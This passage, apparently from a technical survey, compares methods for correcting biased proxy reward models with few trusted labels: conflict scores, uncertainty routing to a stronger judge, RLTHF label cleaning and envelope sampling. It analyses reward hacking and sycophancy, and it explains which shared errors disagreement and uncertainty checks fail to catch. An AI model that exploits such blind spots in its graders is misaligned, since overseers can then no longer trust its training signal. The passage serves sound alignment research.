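Trusted labels can settle this, and a flag reduces the number needed. In the stuck-needle case, the learner needs only one correct trusted label from a flagged context to learn which action is better in all flagged contexts. Finding a flagged context takes 20 draws on average, but only that context needs a label. Without a flag, a random audit needs 45 trusted labels for a 90% chance of including a hard context.

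### How far one correction reaches

One label is enough in this model only because every hard context has the same right answer. Real errors are usually less uniform, so developers need some reason to believe that a correction learned on a few examples will be right for others.

Zhu, De Souza and colleagues (2025), in *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*, give conditions under which proxy data reduces the amount of trusted data needed to learn the true preferences. They consider a large set of comparisons based on a proxy reward and a small set based on the true reward. Training on both gives a policy close to the proxy's, because there are far more proxy comparisons. In their running example, a student doctor is the proxy and an experienced doctor is the source of trusted data. Both see patients with recurring morning headaches. The student blames stress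 and prescribes painkillers, while the experienced doctor knows that a headache on waking can signal something serious and orders a blood test.

As presented at the ICML conference in 2025, the theory has three conditions. The first is that patients whom the student treats alike must also be alike to the expert. More exactly, for any two prompts x₁ and x₂,

distance between the expert's responses ≤ L · distance between the student's responses

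Here L is a constant, and a "response" is the whole probability distribution over possible replies. If the student prescribes painkillers for every morning headache and the expert orders a blood test for each, the student is always wrong, but a single rule corrects all the errors. If the student also prescribes painkillers for afternoon headaches, and the expert agrees, the condition fails because the same student response would need two different corrections. The constant L also limits how far apart the expert's doses can be when the student gives two patients nearly the same dose.

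In the first version of the paper (2024), Zhu and colleagues also required the converse, that patients whom the expert treats alike must be alike to the student. The conference presentation replaces this stricter requirement with the inequality above.

Second, the student must already be able to give every response the expert would give. For example, the student may order blood tests for the wrong patients, but must order them for someone. Otherwise the proxy data contain no example of the response the correction has to produce.

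The third condition is that a small number D of coordinates is enough to describe the responses, and that the mapping between coordinates and responses does not stretch or compress distances too much. This condition is more plausible for medical advice than for arbitrary text, because only a small fraction of possible texts is valid medical advice.

Under these conditions, developers can train the model in two stages. They first use the proxy data to fit a network that encodes each prompt as a few coordinates and decodes those coordinates into a response. They then freeze the encoder and decoder and use the trusted data to fit a small adapter between them, which maps the coordinates that produce the student's response to those that produce the expert's.

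The adapter greatly reduces the number of trusted comparisons that is enough to guarantee a given accuracy e. With the adapter, this number grows roughly as (c/e)^D for some constant c. With trusted data alone, the exponent is instead the dimension of a general-purpose representation of the prompts, which can be far larger than D. If c/e were 10 in both cases, going from 30 dimensions to 3 would reduce the main factor from 10³⁰ to 10³.

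Both numbers are sufficient sample sizes, so the adapter has a better guarantee, but direct learning may need far fewer than 10³⁰ comparisons in practice. The calculation also assumes that the first stage has found the encoder and decoder exactly, and the 2024 version reports no experiments on how much errors in that stage matter.

The first condition has a direct counterpart for a reward model. Suppose a base policy gives adequate answers 98% of the time, excellent ones 1% of the time and bad ones 1% of the time, with true rewards of 0, 1 and −1. The proxy scores adequate answers correctly but gives both excellent and bad answers +1. After training on the proxy, excellent and bad answers are equally common, so the average true reward is 0. Any correction that depends only on the proxy's score must change both groups by the same amount, so the average stays at 0, whereas training on the true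 reward at β = 5 would give 0.60. The recovery fraction is zero, however many trusted labels the developers collect. To do better, the correction has to use something that distinguishes excellent answers from bad ones, such as whether the cited sources exist.

Suppose instead that the proxy gives the excellent answers −1 and the bad ones +1. Reversing its sign corrects it completely, so the recovery fraction is 100%, even though this proxy looks worse. Correction depends more on whether a proxy distinguishes good answers from bad ones than on whether it scores them correctly. Zhu and colleagues draw a similar lesson for recruiting annotators. Medical students may satisfy the conditions because they have learned which details of a case matter, but the researchers would not expect this of crowd workers without medical training.

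Developers can test whether a correction generalises by collecting more trusted labels in the group where they plan to apply it, but a small test is weak evidence. Suppose a correction works for ninety of the hundred bad answers from the earlier example but not for the other ten. If developers collected trusted labels for ten randomly chosen bad answers, they would miss all the exceptions about a third of the time. Yet at β = 8, those ten exceptions are enough to make most of the trained policy's answers bad.

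### The assumptions side by side

The table compares what each result assumes about the location of the errors, the right answers and the reach of a correction.

| What developers need to know | Assumption in each result | Consequence if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Where the errors are | Everitt and colleagues: at most q states are corrupt, and a safe state or more than 2q states give a view of each reward. Gaikwad: an oracle flags every hard context. Zhu and colleagues: none, because the adapter can change any response. | Trusted labels go to outputs that the proxy already scores correctly, and training keeps rewarding the errors. |
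| What the right answer is there | Everitt and colleagues: observations from non-corrupt states are exact. Gaikwad: labels in flagged contexts lean towards the better action. Zhu and colleagues: the trusted comparisons follow the true reward. | The correction replaces one bias with another, or strengthens the original one. |
| How the correction generalises | Everitt and colleagues: none, because the agent checks every state. Gaikwad: the same action is better in all hard contexts. Zhu and colleagues: prompts with similar proxy responses have similar true responses. | The correction misses some errors or changes scores that were right. |

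## Choosing examples by disagreement and uncertainty

Developers rarely have an oracle like Gaikwad's, which flags every context where the feedback is unreliable. Before paying for trusted labels, they have to guess where the proxy is wrong from numbers their models already produce. They can look for disagreement between two models, such as the proxy and the base policy, or for comparisons on which a reward model is uncertain. Developers can find many errors both ways, but they tend to miss biases that the models share or have learned thoroughly.

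### The conflict score

Liu and colleagues look for answers on which the proxy reward and the base policy disagree. The base policy doesn't grade answers, but it gives each one a probability, and a policy fine-tuned on good examples should find good answers more probable than bad ones. Rewards and log-probabilities have different scales, so the researchers standardise both by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. The conflict score is the size of the gap between the two standardised values:

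conflict(x, y) = |z_reward(x, y) − z_policy(x, y)|

Suppose rewards average 0 with a standard deviation of 2, and log-probabilities average −200 with a standard deviation of 50. The base policy produces four answers to a prompt:

| Answer | Reward | z_reward | Log-probability | z_policy | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1.5 | −260 | −1.2 | 2.7 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | −175 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| C | −1 | −0.5 | −155 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
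| D | −3 | −1.5 | −220 | −0.4 | 1.1 |

Answer A has the largest conflict because it has the highest reward and the lowest probability. The average conflict for the prompt is 1.3.

A second measure compares only the rankings. It takes every pair of answers to a prompt and checks whether the reward and the log-probability put them in the same order:

ranking agreement = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

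The result runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. In the example, two of the six pairs are in the same order and four are not, so the agreement is −0.33. Liu and colleagues call this measure the Kendall-Tau distance, although a higher value means more agreement.

Their algorithm, SHF-CAS (selective human-in-the-loop feedback via conflict-aware sampling), uses both measures:

1. Sample N answers to each training prompt from the base policy.
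2. Keep the prompts whose ranking agreement is below a threshold τ and whose average conflict is above a threshold δ.
3. If these prompts have more answers than the labelling budget allows, keep those with the highest average conflict.
4. Get trusted labels for all the answers kept, and fine-tune the reward model on them.
5. Train the policy on the refined reward, then repeat from the new policy if any budget remains.

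Averaging the conflict over a prompt's answers can hide a single badly overrated answer. At δ = 1.2 the example prompt goes to the labellers, but at δ = 1.4 it doesn't, even though answer A has a conflict of 2.7. With eight answers per prompt, if seven have a conflict of 0.5, the eighth must have a conflict above 9.3 for the average to exceed 1.6.

Some errors are large enough to pass this test. In the earlier example of a hundred rare bad answers, each bad answer has a conflict of about 20, because the proxy rates it far above average and the base policy almost never produces it. One such answer among eight samples raises the average conflict to 2.7. But eight samples contain a bad answer only 8% of the time, so the algorithm usually has no bad answer to score.

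### What a conflict can mean

Liu and colleagues give two reasons why a conflict might point to an error. The first is complementary knowledge, where one model has learned about a topic and the other hasn't. For instance, a policy trained on safe replies about fraud may give a good reply that a reward model trained only on other topics scores poorly. A trusted label then shows which model was right, although it changes little if the reward model was the one that knew the topic.

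The second reason is shared ignorance, where neither model has learned enough to score replies reliably and their scores differ as a result. One of the paper's examples is a harmless reply in a category of harm that neither model had seen in training. The base policy gave it a high probability, but the reward model gave it a low score. Liu and colleagues argue that conflicts often indicate such areas, which they consider especially prone to misalignment. But the two models can also agree by chance. If each picks independently and at random between two answers, the policy makes the same mistake in half of the cases where the reward model is wrong.

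The mathematical argument for the conflict score has a gap. Liu and colleagues start from an objective that penalises distance from the base policy, so the optimal policy is the exponential formula given earlier, which includes the base policy's probability as a factor. They omit this factor and state an optimal policy that depends only on the exponential of the reward. Under their version, a good reward would have to rank answers as a good policy does, and a mismatch with the base policy would suggest that one of them is wrong. Under the correct formula, the reward determines how training changes the base policy's probabilities, and it doesn't need to resemble them. A reward proportional to the base policy's log-probability would produce no conflict, but training on it would only make probable answers more probable. For the policy to learn anything new, the reward has to disagree with it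 somewhere. The conflict score is therefore a heuristic, and its usefulness has to be judged from the experiments.

It also appears to depend on answer length. A language model computes an answer's log-probability by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so longer answers usually have lower values. The paper's examples include values of −261.50 and −288.25, which fit sums over whole answers, not averages per token. If tokens average −2, a 100-token answer has a log-probability of −200 and a 150-token answer has −300. With a standard deviation of 50, the extra tokens lower z_policy by 2, enough to produce a conflict above the highest threshold in the experiments even if the longer answer's words are just as typical. Dividing by the number of tokens would remove most of this effect.

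### What the conflict experiments found

The researchers trained the base policy and the reward model to have different gaps in their knowledge. For safety, they used PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of about 82,000 comparisons that covers 19 categories of harm. They fine-tuned the base policy, Pythia-6.9B, on seven categories and the reward model, Pythia-1B, on eight, with one category in common. At least four categories were new to both. For helpfulness, they trained each model on a different 30% of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, with a 10% overlap in prompts.

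A gold reward model or GPT-4o then supplied the trusted labels. The researchers ran one round of correction with no limit on the number of labels and trained the policies with PPO. As a control, they replaced the selected answers with the same number of randomly chosen ones. The gold model scored every policy on test prompts. Its safety score is a cost, so lower is better.

Plain PPO on the uncorrected reward had a safety cost of 3.92 and a helpfulness score of −2.32. With labels from the gold model, the corrected policies scored as follows:

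| Task and threshold δ | Random selection | Conflict selection |
|---|---|---|
| Safety cost, δ = 1.4 | 2.27 | 1.59 |
| Safety cost, δ = 1.5 | 2.29 | 1.60 |
| Safety cost, δ = 1.6 | −0.64 | −2.90 |
| Helpfulness, δ = 1.0 | 0.22 | 2.33 |
| Helpfulness, δ = 1.2 | 0.51 | 2.31 |
| Helpfulness, δ = 1.5 | 1.03 | 3.36 |

Conflict selection did better than random selection in all six comparisons, and again in all six with GPT-4o's labels. The study gives no error bars, but a pattern this consistent is unlikely to be due entirely to luck. Both methods also beat RSO, a baseline that filters sampled answers by their proxy reward and uses no trusted labels. RSO had a safety cost of 2.84 and a helpfulness score of −1.02.

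Much of the improvement came from having trusted labels at all. Random selection achieved 67% to 71% of conflict selection's improvement over plain PPO on safety, and 55% to 61% on helpfulness.

Liu and colleagues note that a higher threshold selects fewer answers but gives better policies, which they take as evidence that strong conflicts mark the most important errors. The random control casts doubt on this. With random selection, the threshold affects only how many answers the researchers label, yet raising δ from 1.5 to 1.6 improved the safety cost by 2.93 with fewer labels, nearly two thirds of the 4.50 gained with conflict selection. Variation between training runs could explain this, or fine-tuning the reward model on more labels may have done harm. Varying the strength of the conflicts with the number of labels fixed would separate these explanations from Liu and colleagues' own.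 The paper's main results omit the number of labels at each threshold, so we can't calculate the gain per label.

The gold model both labelled the answers and graded the policies in these runs, so a policy could have scored well by learning the gold model's particular preferences. The runs with GPT-4o's labels help check for this because the gold model only graded them. Their best safety cost was −3.53 and their best helpfulness score was 3.31, similar to the results above. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on using the same model to label and grade, although the trained policies may still have exploited errors in the gold model.

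We can't calculate a recovery fraction from any of these results because none of them includes a ceiling. The main comparison also leaves out the untrained base policy, so we can't tell whether training on the corrected reward improved the policy or only avoided some of the harm from training on the uncorrected reward.

The conflict remaining after training is a poor substitute for these missing figures. At δ = 1.4, conflict selection left an average conflict of 0.0003 and a safety cost of 1.59. At δ = 1.6, it left more conflict, 0.16, but the policy was much safer, with a cost of −2.90. Liu and colleagues suggest that the disagreements left in a safer model are subtle and matter less.

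### Errors that cause no conflict

Suppose a base policy gives a confident wrong answer 70% of the time and a hedged right one 30% of the time. The proxy shares this bias and scores the wrong answer 1 and the right one 0. Because there are only two answers and both models rank the wrong one higher, their standardised values are identical. Every conflict score is therefore zero, and the algorithm selects no examples for labelling. Training at β = 3 then raises the share of wrong answers from 70% to 98%.

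If the proxy correctly scored the right answer 1 and the wrong answer 0, the conflict would be 3.1 for the right answer and 1.3 for the wrong one, with an average of 1.8. The algorithm would then send this prompt for labelling even at the highest threshold, but it would not do so with the incorrect proxy.

This can easily happen if developers train both models on data from the same annotators. Liu and colleagues reduced the risk by giving their models mostly different training data, so their experiments tested the method under favourable conditions.

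Developers can have several graders score each example and get trusted labels where the graders disagree, but comparing more graders doesn't necessarily help. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that disagreement can come from individual graders' mistakes, which averaging already reduces. It also notes that trusted labels are most useful where the graders share an error, which causes no disagreement.

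*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured how often LLM judges make the same mistakes. On RewardBench, a set of comparisons with known answers, errors had an average correlation of 0.42 between leading proprietary models from different companies, about the same as between different versions of Google's Gemini (0.40). The correlation between a leading proprietary model and an open-weight one was only 0.07.

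The correlation between two judges' errors affects how many of those errors disagreement can expose. Suppose each judge is wrong on 10% of comparisons. At a correlation of 0.42, both are wrong on 4.8% of comparisons, so checking where they disagree misses almost half of each judge's errors. At 0.07, both are wrong on 1.6%, and the check misses about a sixth. A less capable but different model can therefore detect errors better than a second leading model, although real open-weight judges also make more mistakes of their own and so raise more false alarms.

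On PKU-SafeRLHF, the safety dataset that Liu and colleagues used, the leading judges lose most of their advantage in accuracy. The correlation between judges' errors was 0.29 among the open-weight models, 0.32 among the Gemini models, and about 0.58 in a group of GPT, Claude and Grok models. Developers who rely on disagreement between leading models may therefore miss more safety errors than those who use a more varied group.

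### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

A reward model's own uncertainty can also indicate which of its judgments need checking. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) send a comparison to a slower, more accurate judge whenever this uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

They distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Two answers may be about equally good, in which case a better judge can't add much. Or the comparison may be unlike anything in the reward model's training data, in which case a better judge may know more. The method measures the second kind:

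u = √(1 + λ · φᵀΣφ)

Here φ is a list of numbers that describes the comparison, λ is a scaling factor, and Σ is a matrix that records how well the training data cover each direction in the space of descriptions. The value of u is close to 1 for familiar comparisons and higher for unfamiliar ones.

The researchers use a model that takes two answers at once and estimates the difference in reward. Separate scores for each answer are harder to interpret, because two reward models might disagree about an answer's score and still agree on every comparison.

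They fine-tuned the model from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,766 human comparisons and used DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, as the judge. When the judge preferred one answer, its verdict replaced the reward model's estimate with a near-certain preference. On RewardBench, and on RM-Bench, a harder set that tests whether a model prefers style over substance, the accuracies were:

| Benchmark | Share sent to judge | Reward model alone | Random routing | Uncertainty routing | Judge on everything |
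|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 87.3% | 87.5% | 89.2% | 92.3% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 87.3% | 89.1% | 91.6% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 68.0% | 70.0% | 71.6% | 88.1% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 68.0% | 77.1% | 81.9% | 88.1% |

Uncertainty routing closed 86% of the gap between the reward model and the judge on RewardBench when it sent 42.5% of comparisons to the judge, while random routing closed 36%. On RM-Bench, with 44.1% of comparisons sent to the judge, uncertainty routing closed 69% of the gap and random routing closed 45%. The judge took longer on uncertain comparisons, but uncertainty routing still gave better accuracy for the time spent. Sending the most uncertain 9.2% of RewardBench comparisons to the judge took 245 seconds and gave 89.2% accuracy, while sending a random 24.1% took 361 seconds and gave 88.2%.

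On ordinary chat questions in RewardBench, the reward model was right 95.8% of the time and the judge 95.5%, but the two combined were right 98.3% of the time. The two models must have made their errors largely on different comparisons, so they had the complementary knowledge that Liu and colleagues hope to find.

Uncertainty was less useful against systematic bias. The hard part of RM-Bench tests whether a model can recognise better content when style favours the worse response. The reward model alone was right on 44.9% of these comparisons, below chance, while the judge was right on 78.9%. Sending 10.7% of the whole benchmark to the judge raised accuracy on the hard part to 49.2% with uncertainty routing and 48.0% with random routing. When 44.1% of the benchmark went to the judge, uncertainty routing closed 60% of the gap between the reward model and the judge on the hard part, compared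 with 94% on the easy part.

The formula for u helps explain this. More biased data makes the reward model less uncertain about a preference that is still wrong. In a simplified version with one feature and all constants set to 1, u starts at 1.41 for comparisons between a confident answer and a hedged one. After a thousand labels from the hurried annotators in the earlier example, who overrate confidence, u falls to 1.002. The thresholds in the experiments lie between 1.2 and 1.45, so the router would no longer send these comparisons to the judge.

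The same study also used the router to train policies on about 20,000 prompts. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which a strong judge compares answers to difficult questions, the base policy's win rate was 24.5%, and training on the reward model alone raised it to 28.1%. Sending the most uncertain 18.3% of comparisons to DeepSeek-R1 raised it to 29.8%, while sending a random 17.5% raised it to 28.5%. These differences are small and reported without error bars, and random routing at a lower rate scored 26.5%, worse than no routing. Xu, Lu and colleagues didn't train a policy with the judge grading every comparison, so they measure how much of the judge's accuracy routing recovers, but not how much of the judge's effect on behaviour it recovers.

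### Sending probable labelling errors to people

When an LLM has labelled a whole dataset, people can save effort by checking only the labels that look wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, find such labels with a reward model fitted to the LLM's own labels. For each pair they compute

margin = r(answer the LLM preferred) − r(answer it rejected)

A large positive margin means the label fits the general pattern in the LLM's choices. A small or negative margin means the reward model learned no clear pattern that supports the label, or learned the opposite preference from other pairs. The researchers sort all pairs by margin and locate the points where the curve of sorted margins bends sharply. They assume the pairs at the high end have correct labels. They reverse the labels at the extreme low end without human review and send the pairs just above these to human annotators.

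They then fit a new reward model to the cleaned data and repeat the process. In each round they count every human label four times, so that human labels still have influence among the far more numerous LLM labels, and leave out many of the doubtful pairs that nobody has checked. Finally, they use the last reward model to relabel the whole dataset.

With GPT-4o as the first labeller, human labels for 6% of HH-RLHF raised the reward model's accuracy on test pairs from 74.7% to 89.6%. On TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, human labels for 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Relabelling the full datasets and retraining the model gave 91.8% on HH-RLHF and 89.6% on TL;DR.

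The researchers then trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-3B, on the labels from each method. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared its answers with those of the same model before preference training:

| Source of labels | Win rate on HH-RLHF | Win rate on TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels for every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

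If we treat the policy trained on all the human labels as the ceiling, the recovery fraction is 137% on HH-RLHF and 310% on TL;DR. Both exceed 100%, so this policy isn't a real ceiling. On TL;DR, the denominator is also only one percentage point, which is less than the sampling error of a win rate measured on 4,000 prompts.

The researchers had edited the "human" labels because they thought many of the originals were wrong. They fitted a reward model to all the original labels and reversed every label it contradicted, which changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. Training on the edited labels produced a better policy on HH-RLHF, with a win rate of 55.7% compared with 51.0% for the originals. But the editing also made the target easier for RLTHF, because it removed the human judgements that a reward model finds hard to learn. The accuracies above measure agreement with the edited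 labels, so the experiment doesn't show that 6% of ordinary human labels would work as well.

The comparison with random labels overstates the benefit of selection. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues report that each selected human label improved accuracy on HH-RLHF 15.9 times as much as a randomly chosen one. But their random baseline adds human labels to GPT-4o's without the extra weight or the cleaning. In another of their experiments, which started from labels by the weaker GPT-4o mini, five rounds of the full method raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. With selected human labels but without the extra weight and the cleaning, accuracy reached only 75.8%, about the same as the 75.7% with no human labels. A fair test of selection would use the same weighting and cleaning with randomly chosen labels.

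RLTHF has a blind spot similar to the conflict score's, because its reward model learns from the labels it is supposed to check. If GPT-4o prefers answers with fabricated citations in 95% of the relevant pairs, the reward model will learn that preference. The 95% of labels that are wrong then have large margins and look reliable. The 5% that are right look like mistakes, and the method may reverse them automatically. As a safeguard, people check a sample of the high-margin pairs, but this sample is less than 0.1% of the data and can reveal only a widespread problem.

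Cleaning data with few human labels has also worked on a much larger scale. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of open reward models, people verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, about 2% of the final training data, and an automatic process selected tens of millions more. Each verified pair cost between $0.10 and $0.70, so the total was at most about $350,000. Adding 12 million pairs without this selection barely improved the model.

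### How much selection adds to random labels

Each of the three policy experiments includes a run with randomly chosen labels, so we can compare the gains from selection and from random choice. The table below shows each gain over a policy trained without trusted labels. AlpacaEval is another benchmark on which a strong model judges answers, and its scores here are adjusted for length.

| Experiment | Share of comparisons labelled | Gain with selected labels | Gain with random labels | Random gain as share of selected gain |
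|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, safety | Not reported | 6.82 | 4.56 | 67% |
| Liu and colleagues, helpfulness | Not reported | 5.68 | 3.35 | 59% |
| Xu, Lu and colleagues, Arena-Hard | 18% | 1.7 points | 0.4 points | 24% |
| Xu, Lu and colleagues, AlpacaEval | 18% | 1.05 points | 0.58 points | 55% |
| Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, HH-RLHF | 6% | 8.9 points | 3.3 points | 37% |
| Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, TL;DR | 7% | 3.1 points | 0.6 points | 19% |

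Selection helped in every case, but the lowest percentages come from comparisons where the gains were very small or, for RLTHF, where the random baseline was weakened. The experiments by Liu and colleagues had the largest gains relative to their controls, and in those experiments labels on randomly chosen examples produced well over half of the benefit.

Two other studies reach different conclusions about selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title by testing a two-stage rule on modern language models that trained directly on preference pairs. The rule first picks prompts on which the policy is uncertain and then filters the answer pairs by their difference in reward. Random selection may do well because a capable model already produces varied and relevant answers, so a random sample of them is informative. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing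 the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, found a clear advantage for selection when annotators can make only a few comparisons. Their best method pairs answers as in a Swiss chess tournament, where players meet opponents with similar records, and chooses the pairings that should give the most information. It learned preferences significantly better than random pairing. But a method that learns preferences well from few comparisons doesn't necessarily find the errors of a biased proxy.

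Unlike labels chosen by conflict or uncertainty, random labels can reveal an error that all the models share. Developers who select most of their labels by disagreement should therefore still choose some at random. Random sampling requires many labels when the base policy rarely makes the error. To have a 90% chance of seeing even one of the hundred bad answers, developers would need 230 random labels. Envelope sampling is meant to reduce this number by drawing examples from the outputs that training is likely to make common.

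## Choosing examples by where optimisation will lead

Developers can find the outputs that training will make common by training a policy on the uncorrected proxy and inspecting what it produces. Dandapanthula and colleagues develop this idea into envelope sampling, a rule for deciding which outputs to label.

### Why the highest scores matter most

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate how much the top-scoring answers determine the result of training. In their model, the true rewards of the base policy's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The proxy's scores have the same distribution, but the proxy may give them to the wrong answers. At β = 8, 55% of the trained policy's answers come from the tenth with the highest proxy scores, and 0.04% from the tenth with the lowest. Once the trained policy has moved moderately far from the base policy, a proxy that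 ranks just the best tenth correctly produces nearly as good a policy as a perfect proxy does.

Zhang and colleagues take their high-scoring examples from stronger models. GPT-4.1 compares two answers to a prompt and turns their differences into new entries in the judge's rubric, a list of weighted grading criteria. On health prompts, a small Qwen model trained with the initial rubrics won 21.7% of comparisons with a stronger Qwen model. Refining the rubrics on one pair of good answers raised this to 22.4%, on one pair of excellent answers to 26.5%, and on four varied pairs of excellent answers to 34.4%. GPT-4.1 also judged these comparisons, so the policies may partly have learned its preferences. A stronger model's answers also may not contain the mistakes that the policy would learn to make during training.

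### Coverage

Dandapanthula and colleagues ask from which distribution ρ developers should draw the outputs they label. They measure the regret of the final policy, which is how far it falls short of a policy trained on the true reward, counting both true reward and the KL penalty. Their bound on it has two main factors:

regret ≤ (β/2) · coverage factor · remaining error

The remaining error is the variance, over samples from ρ, of the difference between the true and corrected rewards. Variance is the right measure because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the trained policy. The coverage factor is the largest value, over all outputs and all policies that training might produce, of the output's probability under the policy divided by its probability under ρ.

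The proof moves from the corrected reward to the true one in small steps. At each step, the regret depends on the variance of the error under the policy trained on that step's reward. This variance is at most the coverage factor times the variance on labelled samples.

Coverage first came up in offline reinforcement learning. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) explains that, in that setting, coverage determines how large a fixed dataset must be to contain enough information about the best policy. Here, by contrast, developers can choose the data.

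Suppose developers have corrected all but one of the hundred bad answers in the earlier example, and the proxy scores the last one 2 points too high. On base-policy samples, the remaining error is only 0.0004. But training might produce a policy that almost always gives that answer. The base policy gives it once in 10,000 samples, so the coverage factor is about 10,000. At β = 8 the bound on regret is then 16, which offers no reassurance because training on the uncorrected proxy has a regret of only 1.5.

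If the labels were spread evenly over all 101 answers, the coverage factor would be about 101, and a remaining error of 0.0004 would guarantee a regret below 0.17. The uncorrected answer would also be much easier to notice, because it would receive one label in 101 and contribute 0.039 to the remaining error.

### The envelope

For each output, the envelope is the highest probability that any plausible training run could give it. Dividing the envelope by its sum over all outputs gives a probability distribution to sample from. This distribution has the smallest possible worst-case coverage factor, by a theorem that Shtarkov proved in coding theory in 1987. Any other distribution must give some output less probability than this one does, which raises the ratio of the envelope to the sampling probability for that output.

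Which training runs are plausible depends on the method's key assumption, that the true and corrected rewards are both close to the judge's. Each one's difference from the judge's reward must have a standard deviation of at most M on the outputs of the *judge-optimised policy*, which is trained on the uncorrected judge, and must vary by at most S between any two outputs. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption usually can't be verified.

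If an output has probability p under the judge-optimised policy, its envelope value is

p / (p + (1 − p) · exp(−β · σ(p))), where σ(p) = min(M/√(p(1 − p)), S)

Raising one output's score by the largest permitted amount, σ(p), and leaving all other scores unchanged makes that output as probable as possible. This multiplies the output's odds by e^(βσ), which gives the formula. The formula doesn't include the true reward, so developers can compute the envelope from the judge-optimised policy's probabilities before collecting any labels.

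In the example, M = 1 and S = 2 are enough to include the true reward and every partial correction. The largest permitted change multiplies an answer's odds by e¹⁶, or about nine million, so a plausible training run could make any of the 101 answers almost certain. The envelope therefore gives all the answers nearly equal probability, and 99% of the labels go to bad ones.

With bounded scores, developers can always choose M and S large enough to satisfy the assumption. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, for instance, M = 1 and S = 2 allow for any error the judge could make. But larger values spread the labels over more outputs, because the envelope doesn't distinguish harmless rare outputs from harmful ones. In simulations with four bad outputs that the proxy overrated to different degrees, labelling by the envelope removed over 90% of the regret within 16 labels when there were five outputs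 in total. It took up to 64 labels when there were 17 outputs, and a language model has vastly more possible outputs.

The envelope is optimal only in a limited sense, because it minimises the coverage factor but the remaining error also depends on the sampling distribution. Dandapanthula and colleagues replace the remaining error with its largest possible value, S², to get a bound that the envelope does minimise. In the example this bound is about 1,600, a thousand times the actual regret of the uncorrected proxy. That is too loose to predict how much harm will remain, though the theory can still help in deciding where to look for errors.

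### Two ways to sample from it

*Rejection sampling* draws outputs from the judge-optimised policy and keeps each with a probability that is higher for rarer outputs. The kept outputs follow the envelope exactly. Discarded outputs need no trusted labels, but generating them takes computation, and the number of draws per accepted output grows roughly as e^(βS). In the example with S = 2, each accepted answer takes about 88,000 draws.

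The other way is to train a policy whose ordinary outputs follow the envelope. Developers add a bonus between 0 and S to the judge's score, with larger bonuses for outputs that the judge-optimised policy produces less often. In theory, training the base policy on the sum produces the envelope exactly.

Dandapanthula and colleagues tested this on small problems where they could compute the envelope. Natural-gradient training, which accounts for how each update changes the policy's probabilities, came within 1% of the envelope in all 1,458 runs. Adam, a standard optimiser for neural networks, did so in only 1,026 runs when it estimated its updates from sampled outputs, and in only 81 of the 486 runs at the highest pressure, β = 6. Nobody has yet shown that this second way works at scale for language models.

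### The hundred bad answers under the theorem

For problems like the example, Dandapanthula and colleagues prove how many labels each method needs. They assume that developers overwrite the scores of labelled outputs and change nothing else. With 100 bad answers, a total base probability of 0.01, a proxy margin of 1 for bad answers over good ones, β = 8 and 95% confidence, the theorem gives these results:

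- With up to about 7,100 labels on base-policy samples, bad answers still make up at least 78% of the trained policy's output.
- With about 1,540 labels on envelope samples, developers correct every bad answer. Their share of the output falls to 0.0003%, the same as after training on the true reward.

The second result requires both 2M and S to be at least 0.66, so that the envelope gives every bad answer enough probability.

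Both numbers are conservative. After 7,100 base-policy labels, about 49 bad answers typically remain uncorrected and take up 94% of the policy's output. With M = 1 and S = 2, 95% confidence takes about 760 envelope labels or about 76,000 base-policy labels. The difference is a hundredfold because only one in a hundred base-policy samples is a bad answer.

The theorem also shows that no sampling distribution can improve on the envelope by more than a constant factor. For these numbers, its lower limit is only 71 labels. This is weaker than the limit from simple counting, because correcting 100 answers one at a time takes at least 100 labels.

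If the bad answers all cited invented sources, fine-tuning a reward model on one of them might instead correct the scores of all of them. Developers would have a 90% chance of finding a bad answer with 230 base-policy labels, while almost any envelope label would provide one. But the same generalisation could lower the scores of good answers that cite real sources. Envelope labels would do little to prevent this, because in the example only about one in a hundred falls on a good answer. Developers who fine-tune a reward model should therefore also label some ordinary outputs.

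### Sycophancy with two possible answers

The trivia experiment used 58 questions and a model from the Qwen family. The researchers gave the model a factual note supporting the right answer, so it rarely made a mistake before training. Another copy of the model was the judge and rewarded agreement with the user. Each trusted label replaced the judge's score for one answer to one question. The results are averages over 512 random sets of labels.

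Labelling 256 envelope samples reduced the error from 37.7% to 2.1%, while labelling the same number of base-policy samples reduced it only to 33.5%. Training on the true reward at the same β of 4 would have left an error of 0.06%, so the envelope labels recovered 95% of the possible reduction and the base-policy labels 11%. Since the untrained model already scores 92%, the envelope labels mainly kept training from making it worse.

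Each question has one right and one wrong answer, so there are 116 answers to label. Collecting all of them took 450 draws from the envelope but over 14,000 from the base policy. Labelling the first 58 distinct answers sampled from the base policy, which were mostly right answers, left the error at 36.9%, while labelling 58 distinct answers from the envelope reduced it to 19.4%.

With only two answers per question, the envelope is very simple. The researchers set M = 1.5 and S = 3, so a plausible reward could multiply either answer's odds by e¹², about 160,000. Envelope sampling therefore picked the right and wrong answers about equally often. The experiment shows that developers need labels on both answers, but it can't show whether the envelope finds errors better than simpler methods when there are many possible outputs.

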